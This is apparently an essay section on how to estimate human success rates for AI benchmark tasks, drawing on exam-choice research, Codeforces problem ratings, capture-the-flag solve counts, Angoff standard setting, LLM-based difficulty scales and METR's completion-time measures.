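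The post is right that 50% is an arbitrary standard for human-level performance. For 16-hour tasks, it is too demanding if professionals complete 22% of them and too lenient if they complete 80%. METR's attempts don't establish which figure is closer, because the 22% rate includes attempts by people who left for better-paid tasks or didn't know the tools. An AI model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours succeeds more often than METR's baseliners did on tasks of that length, but it may still be less reliable than the reference human Barnes described.

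## Records in which people choose what to attempt

METR paid for its human attempts and got about four per task. Programming contests and hacking competitions have recorded thousands of people attempting tasks that resemble those in AI benchmarks, and evaluators can use many of these records for free. But contestants decided which tasks to attempt and which to abandon, so a success rate from such a record describes the people who chose the task, not everyone who could have tried it. METR's baseliners could also abandon tasks, but METR chose which ones they started.

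Suppose a share c of people choose a task, and a share s of them succeed. If a share u of the people who skipped the task would have succeeded at it, the success rate for everyone is

cs + (1 − c)u.

Records usually contain s and sometimes c. They never contain u, because the people it describes didn't try.

### Exam questions that candidates choose

Educational testers met this problem in exams that let candidates choose their questions. Patterson (2013), in *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items*, traces the practice back at least to an Oxford exam of 1858. An earlier version of the Advanced Placement chemistry exam, which American high school students take, had candidates answer three of five problems. There are ten ways to choose three problems from five, so the exam was in effect ten different tests. To compare candidates fairly, the examiners had to adjust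 for differences in difficulty between these tests, an adjustment psychometricians call equating.

Suppose 100 students choose between questions A and B. Sixty choose A and 45 of them succeed, while forty choose B and 20 succeed. The success rates are 75% for A and 50% for B, but either question could be the harder one. If all 100 had answered A, the success rate could have been anything from 45% to 85%, depending on how the other forty did. For B, the range is 20% to 80%. Having more students take the exam would not by itself narrow these ranges.

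Examiners can narrow the ranges by assuming that students who skipped a question would have done as well as equally able students who chose it. They can then use item response theory, including the Rasch model, to fill in the missing answers. However, Wainer, Wang and Thissen (1994), in *How Well Can We Compare Scores on Test Forms*, warn that the usual equating methods do not strictly apply when candidates choose, because whether a student skips a question may depend on how she would have answered it. A student who has just revised acids will probably pick the problem on acids, and she is more likely to get it right than a classmate who skips it, even if the two are equally good at chemistry overall.

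Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, conclude that examiners who want to offer a choice of questions need answers from an unselected sample of fully motivated candidates. The sample must be unselected because people who choose a question may differ from those who don't. Motivation matters because people who have to answer a question they would have skipped may not try very hard.

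The same researchers ran an experiment to see how candidates would have done on the questions they skipped. In *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams That Allow Examinee Choice* (Wang, Wainer and Thissen, 1995), students chose among several multiple-choice questions and then had to answer all of them. The participants were 213 high school students who took the AP chemistry exam, according to Wang's 1993 report. Researchers can therefore compare s and u directly for each question. An ordinary exam with a choice of questions produces no data for testing the assumption about u.

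Wang, Wainer and Thissen concluded that an exam that offers a choice of questions can be fair only when the choice is unnecessary. If overall ability captures everything that affects success, examiners can equate the questions by adjusting scores for difficulty, which cancels any advantage from picking an easier one. If candidates still benefit from choosing, they must know some topics better than their overall ability suggests, so the assumption behind the equating is false.

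Patterson describes a 1997 experiment by Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang, who showed students two of four essay topics, asked which they preferred, and had them write on both. Between 61% and 92% of students got their higher mark on the topic they preferred, depending on the topic. Choosing at random would have produced about 50%, so students had some idea of which topic they would do better on but were often wrong.

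In a 1999 experiment with the Graduate Record Examinations, Powers and Bennett found that people who chose an essay prompt scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher on it than people who had to answer it. If the pass mark were the second group's average score, 50% of that group would pass, compared with 54% to 58% of the people who chose the prompt. Gabrielson, Gordon and Engelhard found no significant benefit from choice in a study of persuasive writing.

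These effects are small, probably because essays mostly test general skills that carry over between topics. The effects could be much larger for tasks that need a particular tool. In the invented CUDA example, 80% of programmers who knew CUDA succeeded and 10% of the others did. If one programmer in a hundred knew CUDA and only those programmers chose the task, the recorded success rate would be 80%, while the rate for all programmers would be about 11%.

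No standard correction is likely to work, because self-selection can raise or lower success rates. Fitzpatrick and Yen found that third-grade and fifth-grade pupils who chose the easiest questions tended to have below-average test scores, which would make those questions look harder than they were. But the MAA's review of Wainer's 2011 book reports that less able students tend to choose less wisely, which would make the harder questions look harder still. Patterson simulated several ways of choosing and found that his statistical model estimated the questions' characteristics well when students chose at random, but made serious errors when only the more able students could tell which question was easier.

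### Acceptance rates on programming sites

Many programming sites publish an acceptance rate for each problem, which is the number of accepted submissions divided by the total number of submissions. This rate counts submissions instead of people, so it can differ from the share of people who solve the problem. Suppose 100 people attempt a problem. Sixty solve it on their third submission, and the other forty give up after five. The success rate is 60%, but only 60 of the 380 submissions are correct, so the acceptance rate is 16%. If the forty had given up after one submission each, the acceptance rate would have been 27%, although the same people would have solved the problem.

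The acceptance rate excludes people who read a problem but submit nothing, and it rises when people submit copies of a published solution. If another hundred people submitted copies in the first case, the rate would rise from 16% to 33%.

### What a Codeforces rating adjusts for

Codeforces, a site that hosts regular programming contests, has a better measure. It gives every contestant a rating based on their contest results, much as chess does. In 2018 its founder, MikeMirzayanov, added ratings for the problems on the same scale. A contestant whose rating equals the problem's should have about an even chance of solving it during a typical contest. For a contestant rated R and a problem rated D, the chance is approximately

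p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400)).

Someone rated 200 points above the problem has a 76% chance of solving it, and someone rated 400 points above has a 91% chance. This is the Rasch model on a different scale, with one unit of ability equal to about 174 points.

chenmark (2016), in *Rating the Difficulty of Codeforces Problems*, had already worked out a similar rating by treating each problem as a contestant who loses to everyone who solves it. If five out of ten contestants rated 2000 solve a problem, it gets a rating of 2000. If seven solve it, the rating is 1852, and if nine solve it, 1618.

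The calculation accounts for the contestants' strength. The table applies the formula to one problem in three contests, each with ten equally rated contestants.

| Contestants' rating | Number who solve the problem | Success rate | Estimated problem rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 1982 |
| 2000 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 2000 |
| 2400 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 2018 |

The success rate varies by 80 percentage points, while the problem rating hardly changes. So among people who enter contests and try the problem, using the rating removes much of the dependence on who attempts it.

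### What the rating leaves open

AI evaluators use these ratings to rate AI models on the same scale as people. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) and *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) both treat each model as a virtual contestant. The latter describes problem ratings as calibrated against "the entire community of human participants". Those participants are people who enjoy timed programming puzzles enough to enter contests. A professional engineer who has never entered one has no rating, and the contest records don't show what it would be.

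Even among Codeforces users, a 50% chance of success can be a demanding standard. *CodeElo* (2025) lists user ratings from November 2024, when the median was a little under 1100 and the 90th percentile was 1603. A user rated 1600, higher than about nine in ten users, therefore has a 50% chance of solving a problem rated 1600, while the median user has roughly a 5% chance.

Problem ratings also depend on who counts as a contestant. chenmark points out that Codeforces did not count users as participants if they solved nothing, which lowered his problem ratings, especially when a contest's first problem was hard.

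A more serious difficulty is that contestants do not all open the same problems. Most start with the early ones and may never reach the last. Suppose 100 contestants rated 2000 enter a contest and 30 solve the last problem. If the other 70 count as failures, the problem's rating is 2147. If only 40 contestants opened it and the other 60 are excluded, its rating is 1809. The first rating reflects how often people solve the problem in a contest, where they must divide their time among several problems. The second is closer to what a benchmark needs, since an AI model usually gets each task separately, but it is based on 40 people who may have opened the problem because it suited them.

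Contestants also watch the scoreboard and choose problems that others have already solved, so an easy problem that nobody opens early can stay unsolved for hours. In one team contest, a problem with a long description was rated 2500, but one user estimated its real difficulty at about 1500 and attributed the gap to teams being too lazy to read it.

Some problems appear in two Codeforces contests, one for stronger contestants (Div. 1) and one for weaker contestants (Div. 2). Comparing their difficulty ratings from the two contests directly tests whether the ratings depend on who attempts the problems. chenmark found a strong linear relationship between the two sets of ratings, but the Div. 1 ratings tended to be lower. He suggests that this is partly because Div. 2 contestants reach the shared problems later in their contest and have less time for them. Adjusting for contestants' own ratings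 can account for their ability, but not for where a problem comes in the contest.

The ratings are least reliable when hardly anyone in the contest is near the problem's level. *Setting problem difficulties*, a user's post from April 2020, discusses a problem rated 2600 at the end of a contest for lower-rated contestants (Div. 3). People rated 2600 should have had an even chance of solving it, but those who took part unofficially solved the whole set in about an hour. The formula can produce such a rating from weak contestants' results alone. If one in a thousand contestants rated 1400 solves a problem, its rating is 2600, even if most of the others ran out of time.

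Another Codeforces user, greateric, suggested in 2026 giving each problem a second number, because some problems are "hit or miss" and others are more standard. The number would work roughly like Birnbaum's discrimination number, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability.

### Solve counts in security competitions

Evaluators of AI hacking ability often use capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs), in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden string of text called a flag. Organizers publish how many teams solved each task. Unlike Codeforces ratings, these counts are not adjusted for how strong the teams were. To turn a count into a success rate, an evaluator must decide how many teams to divide by.

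Palisade Research entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in several hacking competitions, described in *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025). In one of them, ASIS CTF, 715 teams registered and 368 solved at least one task. Thirty-two teams solved a cryptography task called Empties, which is 4.5% of the registered teams and 8.7% of those that solved at least one task. If 80 teams had opened Empties, the success rate among them would be 40%.

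| Denominator | Teams | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Registered teams | 715 | 4.5% |
| Active teams | 368 | 8.7% |
| Teams that opened the task (supposed) | 80 | 40% |

In the 4.5% figure, teams that signed up but never took part count as failures. The 8.7% figure excludes them, but it also excludes teams that worked hard and solved nothing, and teams that never looked at Empties still count as failures. The 40% figure covers teams that chose to open the task, perhaps because they had a good cryptographer, and some of them may have glanced at the files and left.

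None of these is the success rate the 368 active teams would have had if all of them had seriously attempted Empties. The formula for self-selection gives a range from 8.7%, if none of the 288 teams that didn't open it could have solved it, to 87%, if all 288 could have. If those teams would have succeeded half as often as the teams that opened it, the rate would be 24%.

Competition organisers could at least publish how many participants opened each task. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that Hack The Box, a company that runs capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs), already measures how long a typical participant takes from first accessing a task to submitting the flag. First access means downloading the files or starting the task's server, so the company's records should show who opened each task.

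Denominators from different events are easy to mix up. Reworr and colleagues give the success rate for a task called Control as 9% in one place (36 of 368 teams) and about 7% in another (36 of 474). But 474 is the number of teams in a different competition, CorCTF, so one of the two rates must be wrong.

The denominator also changes how an AI model ranks against people. GPT-5 finished 25th at ASIS CTF, ahead of 93% of active teams or 97% of registered ones. Petrov and Volkov ran two competitions with AI entrants. In the larger one, the best AI agent came 859th, which was in about the top 10% of the 8,129 human teams that registered and the top 21% of those that solved at least one challenge. In the smaller one, the best agent was in the top 5% of registered teams and the top 13% of those that solved at least one challenge.

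A team's success rate also differs from a person's. The larger competition had 18,369 players, a little over two per registered team. If each member of a five-person team had an independent 10% chance of solving a task, the team would have a 41% chance.

Petrov and Volkov note that the entrants ranged from casual players to professionals, and they measure a team's expertise by its leaderboard position. This measure is reasonable for studying how quickly experts work, but it would be circular for studying success rates. The top 1% of teams rank there because they solved the most tasks, so their success rates on those tasks are bound to be high.

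### First-solve times

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) measures a task's difficulty by its first-solve time, which is how long the first team took to solve it. This avoids having to decide who counts as having attempted the task. The benchmark contains 40 tasks from four series of competitions, with first-solve times from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. First-solve time helped predict which tasks the AI models of 2024 could solve. Without hints, the models solved no task with a first-solve time above 11 minutes, but most of their attempts at the other tasks succeeded.

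First-solve times still depend on who enters. The fastest team at Empties took 25 minutes, while the median solving team took 5 hours and 52 minutes, so a few exceptional teams can determine the result. First-solve times also tend to fall as more teams enter. Suppose the median team would need six hours for a task, and about two thirds of teams would need between three and twelve hours. If all the teams start at once and keep working until they finish, the fastest of 50 will typically take about 78 minutes, the fastest of 500 about 45 minutes, and the fastest of 4,500 about 30 minutes. *Cybench* combines tasks from competitions with about 500 to 4,500 teams, so the same task could have quite different first-solve times depending on which competition it appeared in.

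Zhang, Perry and colleagues acknowledge that the times depend on the competitors and on the method of calculation. For Hack The Box, they used the times of the fastest of the eight teams that solved every task, though another team may have been faster on any one task. For the task MOTP, the organisers announced the first solves 4 hours and 52 minutes into the contest. A second batch of tasks had come out after four hours, and MOTP was labelled easy, so the researchers assumed it belonged to that batch and recorded 52 minutes. If MOTP was in the first batch, the true time could be more than five times as long.

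These times also usually run from when the organisers release a task, not from when the team opens it. A team that spends 5 hours on other tasks and then solves Empties in 50 minutes has a recorded time of 5 hours and 50 minutes. A task that strong teams leave until last will look hard by this measure even if it is easy.

People in recent records may also have had help from AI. Reworr and colleagues observed that at least one in four participants at another CTF event used it. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), 41 participants in a 24-hour university competition worked with an AI assistant that the researchers provided. Evaluators who want success rates for people working without AI may have to rely on older competitions, but the solutions to those tasks are more likely to be in AI models' training data.

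## Estimating success rates for people who were never tested

Contest records don't show how people would have done on the tasks they skipped. Professional examiners face a larger gap, because they often have to set a pass mark before anyone has sat the exam. They usually ask experts to estimate how often a certain kind of candidate would answer each question correctly. Researchers have recently asked language models for similar estimates, including for the whole world population.

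### Experts who imagine a candidate

Examiners use the Angoff method to set pass marks for medical tests such as Step 1 of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. A panel of judges imagines a minimally competent candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. As *Insights into the Angoff method* explains, each judge estimates the proportion of such candidates who would answer each question correctly, then adds up the estimates. The pass mark is the average of the judges' totals. If three judges have totals of 58, 61 and 67 on a 100-question exam, the pass mark is 62.

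The method lets examiners choose any reference population they can describe, but the judges may not all imagine the same one. *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* warns that judges may have very different ideas of a borderline candidate, and that specialists may not know what candidates at that level have learned. Burr, Zahra and colleagues (2017), in *Angoff anchor statements*, add that the wording used to define the candidate varies in practice. They would rather ask judges what minimum performance is acceptable from every candidate. That may be a better way to set a pass mark, but the result is a requirement rather than an estimate of how many people would succeed.

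*Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* reports how accurately eight judges estimated a borderline student's chance of answering each question correctly on two 90-question tests. The researchers gave the tests to 358 students and used item response theory to calculate these chances. The judges' estimates were off by 14 percentage points on average. For a question that 60% of borderline students could answer, a typical estimate might be 46% or 74%. On the first test, the most accurate judge was off by 12 points and the least accurate by 16.

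Expert guesses are about as accurate as testing eight people. If a question's true success rate is 50%, the observed rate among eight people is also wrong by 14 points on average, and the rate among four people, METR's usual number, is wrong by 19 points. An expert's guess can therefore be more accurate than an estimate from four attempts, at least when the expert knows the candidates as well as medical teachers know their students.

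Extra estimates from judges help less than extra attempts by test-takers, however, because judges can share the same mistakes. In one study cited in *Insights into the Angoff method*, discussion brought judges' estimates closer together but no closer to the proportions of candidates who answered correctly. Novice judges also tend to keep their estimates near the average, so they overestimate success rates on hard questions and underestimate them on easy ones.

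### Language models as judges of medical questions

Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, gave 12 language models a similar task, using retired USMLE questions and questions from the PANCE, the US exam for physician assistants. The researchers told the models who the candidates were, showed them each question with its answer options, and asked them to place it on a scale from 0, for the question that the most candidates answered correctly, to 100, for the question that the fewest did.

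The rankings from the best model, Claude Opus 5, had a correlation of 0.44 with the real order of difficulty on 201 USMLE questions and 0.49 on 158 PANCE questions. The winning system in a 2024 competition reached only about 0.25 on the USMLE questions. Data from people outside the target group can be much more accurate than the model's rankings. In the ROAR-CAT reading test, the correlations between different groups of children were above 0.8.

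Xiong and colleagues cite a study by Razavi and Powers that got better results on other material, with correlations as high as 0.87 on mathematics and reading questions for American children from kindergarten to fifth grade. Those questions probably vary more in difficulty than questions for people who have all finished medical training, which would make them easier to rank by difficulty.

Most of the models also rated the medical questions as easier than they were. The scale spread questions evenly from 0 to 100, so the ratings should have averaged about 50. GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings averaged 19 on the USMLE and 12 on the PANCE, and it never gave a rating above 68.

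One likely reason is that language models know many facts. In one PANCE question, a woman with a history of several conditions wants a copper contraceptive coil, and the candidate must pick the condition that rules it out. The answer is Wilson disease, in which copper builds up in the body. A candidate who has never learned about this would get little help from the case, but a language model has probably read about it many times.

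Xiong and colleagues tried to correct the models' judgement with real data. For each exam, they showed Claude Opus 5 several hundred questions with their true difficulties and had it write a guide to what makes questions hard. The PANCE guide cited the Wilson disease question as one whose answer depends on a rarely taught fact. With the guides, GPT-5.6 Sol's highest ratings rose to about 90, and most models did better at sorting USMLE questions into five broad bands. But all five commercial models became worse at ranking individual questions on both exams.

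### Levels that stand for shares of humanity

Angoff judges estimate success for one kind of candidate on one exam. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to rate any text question on scales that refer to people in general. The paper's collection, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), contains 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o, a language model, rated each question from 0 (no demand) to 5+ on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences, following a written guide for each scale.

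Each level is supposed to be ten times rarer than the one below. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l. Zhou and colleagues also give a formal rule, which amounts to finding how large a random group must be before it will almost certainly include someone who succeeds. If a share p of people can answer the question, the chance that a group of n includes at least one of them is

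1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A question is at level l if the chance that at least one person answers it correctly is at least 95% in a group of 10^l people, but not in a group a tenth of that size. In a group of n people, this chance reaches 95% when the individual success rate p is about 3/n.

| Level | Share who succeed, by the rule of thumb | Group size in the formal rule | Lowest share allowed by the formal rule |
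|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly everyone | 10 | 26% |
| 2 | 1 in 10 | 100 | 3% |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.003% |

The two rules agree only roughly. A question that one person in 10,000 can answer is at level 5 under both, but the formal rule also assigns level 5 to a question that one in 30,000 can answer. Romero and colleagues, who build on these levels, also describe level 5 as about one in 100,000.

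Zhou and colleagues chose the tenfold steps without testing people. They thought of the knowledge levels as roughly elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Based on statistics on how many people reach each stage, and on how specialised education becomes, they judged that a factor of ten was about right. They then extended it to all the other scales.

Such estimates can be far off. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the person being tested is asked where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this might be level 4 for understanding other minds, which would mean that one person in 1,000 gets it right, but most children can do it by about the age of five.

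Five of the researchers checked GPT-4o's ratings on samples of questions. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, the researchers' average agreement with one another was 0.83, and GPT-4o's average agreement with their consensus was 0.86. This is good evidence that people and language models understand the guides in the same way, but both could still be wrong about how many people would succeed. For example, they could agree that a question is at level 4 when half the world can answer it.

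Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) stress in the *Nature* version of their paper that the levels do not depend on any population of benchmarks or AI systems. This is an advantage over item response theory, whose difficulty estimates can change with the choice of models. But the spacing of the levels still refers to a population of people.

### Calibrating the levels to the world population

Romero and colleagues set out to replace the rule of thumb with human data. They collected text-only questions with known success rates from five sources:

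- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds;
- TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for fourth and eighth graders;
- ICAR, a set of free reasoning tests, whose original sample of nearly 97,000 people had an average age of 26 and lived mostly in the United States;
- UK Biobank, a health study in which 168,415 middle-aged and older adults took a two-minute reasoning test;
- ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions that 189 residents of the United States and Britain answered.

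A language model rated each question on the ADeLe scales. Romero and colleagues then asked five language models to convert the success rate of the people tested into an estimate for the whole world's population, using 27 wordings of each prompt. For example, in one PISA question, students had to calculate a man's walking speed using a formula that relates the length of his pace to his steps per minute, and only 19% answered correctly. The researchers gave the models the question, the 19% and a description of the students, and asked for the probability that a randomly chosen person in 2025 would answer correctly under similar exam conditions. They told the models to consider age, health, access to education, forgetting and cognitive decline. The target population includes babies and people with dementia, so it may not be the one an evaluator wants.

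The next step converts the estimated world success rate p into a level:

L = −log_B(p).

B is the base, the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. With a base of 10, a 10% success rate is level 1 and a 1% rate is level 2. If a model lowered the success rate for the walking question from 19% to 5%, the question's level would rise from 0.7 to 1.3.

Finally, Romero and colleagues checked whether 10 was the right base for each ability. They took the questions on which that ability had the highest rating or tied for it, averaged the estimated difficulty at each ADeLe level, and fitted a straight line to the averages. A line with slope m gives a calibrated base of 10^m, so a slope of 1 would confirm the tenfold steps. The table gives some of the results. Its last column shows how many times rarer success is at level 5 than at level 2, which should be 1,000 if the base is 10.

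| Ability or demand | Calibrated base | Fall in success from level 2 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 32.0 | 33,000 times |
| Attention | 17.2 | 5,100 times |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 300 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 130 times |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 5 times |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 4 times |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 2 times |

If these figures are right, the same level means very different things on different scales. But each line is based on at most five averages. For understanding other minds, the line sloped the wrong way, so questions with higher ratings appeared easier. Romero and colleagues think this happened because they had too few examples at levels 3 and 4.

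Guessing may explain some of the low bases. All the ICAR and UK Biobank questions are multiple-choice, so their success rates will rarely fall much below what guessing achieves, however much reasoning they demand. Language models supplied both the ADeLe levels and the world success rates, so a shared error about what people find hard could affect both sides of the comparison.

### How well the adjustment works

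The calibration depends on whether language models can estimate one population's success rate from another's. Romero and colleagues tested this by giving the models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the people in one country, and asking for the rate among everyone who took the test. They knew the true overall rate, so they could check whether the models' estimates were closer to it than the subgroup's unadjusted rate. The table gives the range across the five models.

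| Test | Mean error without adjustment | Mean error with adjustment | Correlation without adjustment | Correlation with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 6.8 points | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| TIMSS | 12.9 points | 12.1 to 16.4 points | 0.83 | 0.53 to 0.71 |

On ICAR, all five models reduced the error, and GPT-5 Chat cut it by more than half. On TIMSS, three of the five increased it, and the other two reduced it by less than a point. The TIMSS correlations were also lower with adjustment than without, which suggests that the unadjusted rates were better for ranking the questions.

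The correlations are not quite comparable, because 0.83 is an average over separate countries, while the adjusted figures combine all countries. Combining them can lower a correlation because some countries do better than others on every question. However, Romero and colleagues also sorted countries into two clusters by how well the adjustment worked. The correlation was about 0.59 in the better cluster and 0.02 in the other. Both are well below 0.83, so the adjustment probably made the rankings worse.

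The better cluster consisted mainly of Western and English-speaking countries, including the United States, England and Australia. The other included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues attribute the difference to cultural distance from the models' training data, and argue that it shows the method fails predictably. But most people live outside Western and English-speaking countries, so a world estimate depends most on the populations for which the method seems to work worst.

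Even excellent results on these tests would not validate the extrapolation to the world population, because each subgroup was part of the sample it was used to predict. Women, for example, made up 66% of the original ICAR sample. If 60% of women and 50% of men answered a question correctly, the rate for the whole sample would be 57%, so the women's unadjusted rate would be only three points too high. Almost everyone in the world is outside the sample, and many people are much older or younger than the typical ICAR participant or have had far less schooling.

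The models also gave widely different estimates of the world's success rate. The appendix compares these estimates with the success rates of the people who took the tests. On ICAR, the average gap was 17 percentage points for DeepSeek v3.1 and 34 for Grok 3. On TIMSS, it was 9 points for DeepSeek v3.1 and 43 to 45 for the other four models. If 60% of the students had answered a TIMSS question correctly, one model might estimate a world success rate of 51% and another 16%. Nobody knows the true rate, so the estimates further from the test-takers' results could be the more accurate ones, although Romero and colleagues treat a large gap as an error.

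On a scale with tenfold steps, 51% and 16% are only half a level apart, so the levels may be usable as rough categories even when the percentages are unreliable.

### Tasks that nobody in the sample solves

All the source tests consist of questions that a fair number of people can answer. The top of the scale is much harder to check. If a share p of people can do a task, the chance that n people all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate, which is about 3/n when n is large. ADeLe's formal rule uses the same arithmetic. If 1,000 people all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The bound rises to 3% if 100 people all fail, and to 26% if ten do. If all four of METR's baseliners fail a task, the bound is 53%, so half of such people might still be able to do it.

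To show that at most one person in 100,000 can do a task, an evaluator would need about 300,000 people to attempt it and all fail. If the true rate were one in 100,000, there would be a 95% chance that at least one person in a group that size would succeed. Estimating the rate to within about 50% either way would take roughly 16 successes, and therefore about 1.6 million people. Even UK Biobank's 168,415 participants would have been too few to show that a question was this hard. At METR's cost of roughly $270 per attempt, 300,000 attempts at a single task would cost about $80 million.

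It would be cheaper to test only specialists and multiply their success rate by their share of the population. Suppose one person in a million uses oxDNA regularly, and 90% of them could fix the faulty input files from METR's task. They would contribute 0.9 successes per million people. But if one in 100,000 of everyone else could also fix the files, they would add about ten successes per million, and any affordable sample would probably miss them. The estimate based on specialists would then be about one-twelfth of the world's actual success rate.

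Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that ADeLe has very few high-quality questions at level 5 or above. To add more, someone would have to judge that a question belongs there, and expert judgement is also less reliable at these levels. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that difficulty labels lose their meaning once people can no longer tell a hard question from an ambiguous or badly posed one. An Angoff judge can picture a medical student struggling with a question because the judge understands the answer. A mathematician who can neither solve a problem nor follow the proposed solution has little basis for deciding whether one person in 100,000 could solve it or nobody could.

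Marro and colleagues conclude that difficulty at this level must come from observed results. In their method, AI models write mathematics questions for one another. A question counts only if the answer given by the model that wrote it survives criticism from all the other models and nobody shows that the question is badly posed. People step in only when the models judging a dispute disagree, and they check only a specific claim, such as whether a counterexample refutes one step of a proof. The researchers then use a formula of the same form as the Rasch model to assign each AI model a strength and each question a difficulty.

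This method avoids asking people to solve or rate questions they do not understand. But it estimates difficulty from the successes and failures of eight AI models, and a question's difficulty for AI models is often a poor guide to its difficulty for people. The method can rank questions by difficulty for these models, but it cannot produce human success rates.

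## Whether completion time depends less on who attempts the task

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. This would have an advantage over using success rates if completion time depended less on who attempts the task. In the AXRP interview, Rein said that success probability depends heavily on the choice of people, and Filan replied that time horizons seemed to depend on it to a similar degree.

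Rein was not so sure, because he thinks a success carries much more information than a failure. If someone fixes the oxDNA files in nine minutes, at least one person can do the job that quickly, however METR found that person. A failure is harder to interpret, because people also fail for reasons that have little to do with difficulty.

### How METR calculates a time

METR's time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If three people finish in one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 8, or about 2.5 hours, while the ordinary average is 3.7 hours. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because completion times are spread roughly evenly around it on a logarithmic scale, and because it better predicts which tasks AI models can do. If a fourth person gives up after six hours, the result doesn't change, because failed attempts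 aren't counted.

Kwa and colleagues leave out failures partly because many had causes that would not affect an AI model, and partly because they would need many more attempts per task to estimate how the chance of success rises with time spent.

A few successful completion times are enough to estimate a task's length fairly well. METR estimated in March 2026 that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. By the same estimate, the geometric mean of four successful times would usually be within a factor of 1.7. That is precise enough to be useful when tasks range from one second to 30 hours. Four attempts give a much less precise estimate of a success rate. If the true rate is 50%, the estimate will be 25% or 75% half the time.

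This supports Rein's claim about information, but Filan asked about the choice of people. Collecting more completion times reduces random error but doesn't show how long a different group would have taken.

### When people differ in whether they can do the task

Suppose 80% of the people who know a tool succeed at a task that requires it, and they take 60 minutes. Only 10% of the people who don't know the tool succeed, and they take 180 minutes. If a share f of the group knows the tool, the share of successes that come from those people is

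w = 0.80f / (0.80f + 0.10(1 − f)),

and the success-conditioned time is 60^w × 180^(1−w) minutes.

| Share who know the tool | Success rate | Share of successes from people who know it | Success-conditioned time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 180 minutes |
| 5% | 14% | 30% | 130 minutes |
| 20% | 24% | 67% | 87 minutes |
| 50% | 45% | 89% | 68 minutes |
| 80% | 66% | 97% | 62 minutes |
| 100% | 80% | 100% | 60 minutes |

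When the share of people who know the tool rises from 20% to 80%, the success rate rises from 24% to 66%, but the completion time falls only from 87 to 62 minutes. The time changes less because it is calculated only from successful attempts, and most people who don't know the tool fail. Even when they make up four fifths of the group, they account for only a third of the successes.

The curve fitted to METR's baseliners roughly converts success rates into times, so the two measures can be compared. On that curve, the success rate falls from 66% to 24% as tasks lengthen from half an hour to about 13 hours. Changing the group would therefore make the same task look 26 times longer by its success rate, but only 1.4 times longer by its completion time. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of completion time, since the curve would probably be steeper if fewer baseliners had quit for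 reasons unrelated to difficulty.

Rein's argument works less well when hardly anyone in the group knows the tool. Between the first and third rows of the table, the time falls by more than half. A small sample also makes the time unreliable. With four attempts and a 24% success rate, there is a 33% chance that nobody succeeds, which leaves no time to report. There is a 42% chance that exactly one person succeeds, and the recorded time is then either 60 or 180 minutes, depending on who succeeded.

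### When people differ in speed

The opposite happens when everyone can do the task but some people are much faster. METR's comparison of its maintainers with outside contractors comes close to this case. Kwa and colleagues took real repair jobs from an internal codebase, recorded how long the maintainers needed, and paid contractors to attempt some of the same jobs. Maintainers then scored the solutions as they would a colleague's work. A score of 1 meant they could accept the solution as it was, 0.75 meant it had only trivial flaws, and 0.25 meant it needed minor changes first.

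| Job | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| Issue 9-2 | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (slightly different version) | 1 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |

On Issue 1, a plotting program that crashed because it could not find a file or folder, the maintainer and the contractor both earned full marks, but the contractor took 16 times as long. If every maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and every contractor in 81, the success rate would be 100% for any mixture of the two, but the success-conditioned time would be 46 minutes in a group with 20% maintainers and 9 minutes in a group with 80%. Excluding failures would not reduce this difference, because there are none.

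There are only four comparisons, apparently with one contractor each, so the exact ratios mean little. But the gap is much larger than the usual variation among METR's baseliners, and it affects what the times predict about AI. Issue 11 required simple comments in ten Python files. A five-minute task should have been easy for the better models of the time, yet none of the three models tested completed it in about 30 runs. Kwa and colleagues found that the contractors' times predicted the models' results better overall, and suggest that time horizons correspond better to the work of someone with little context.

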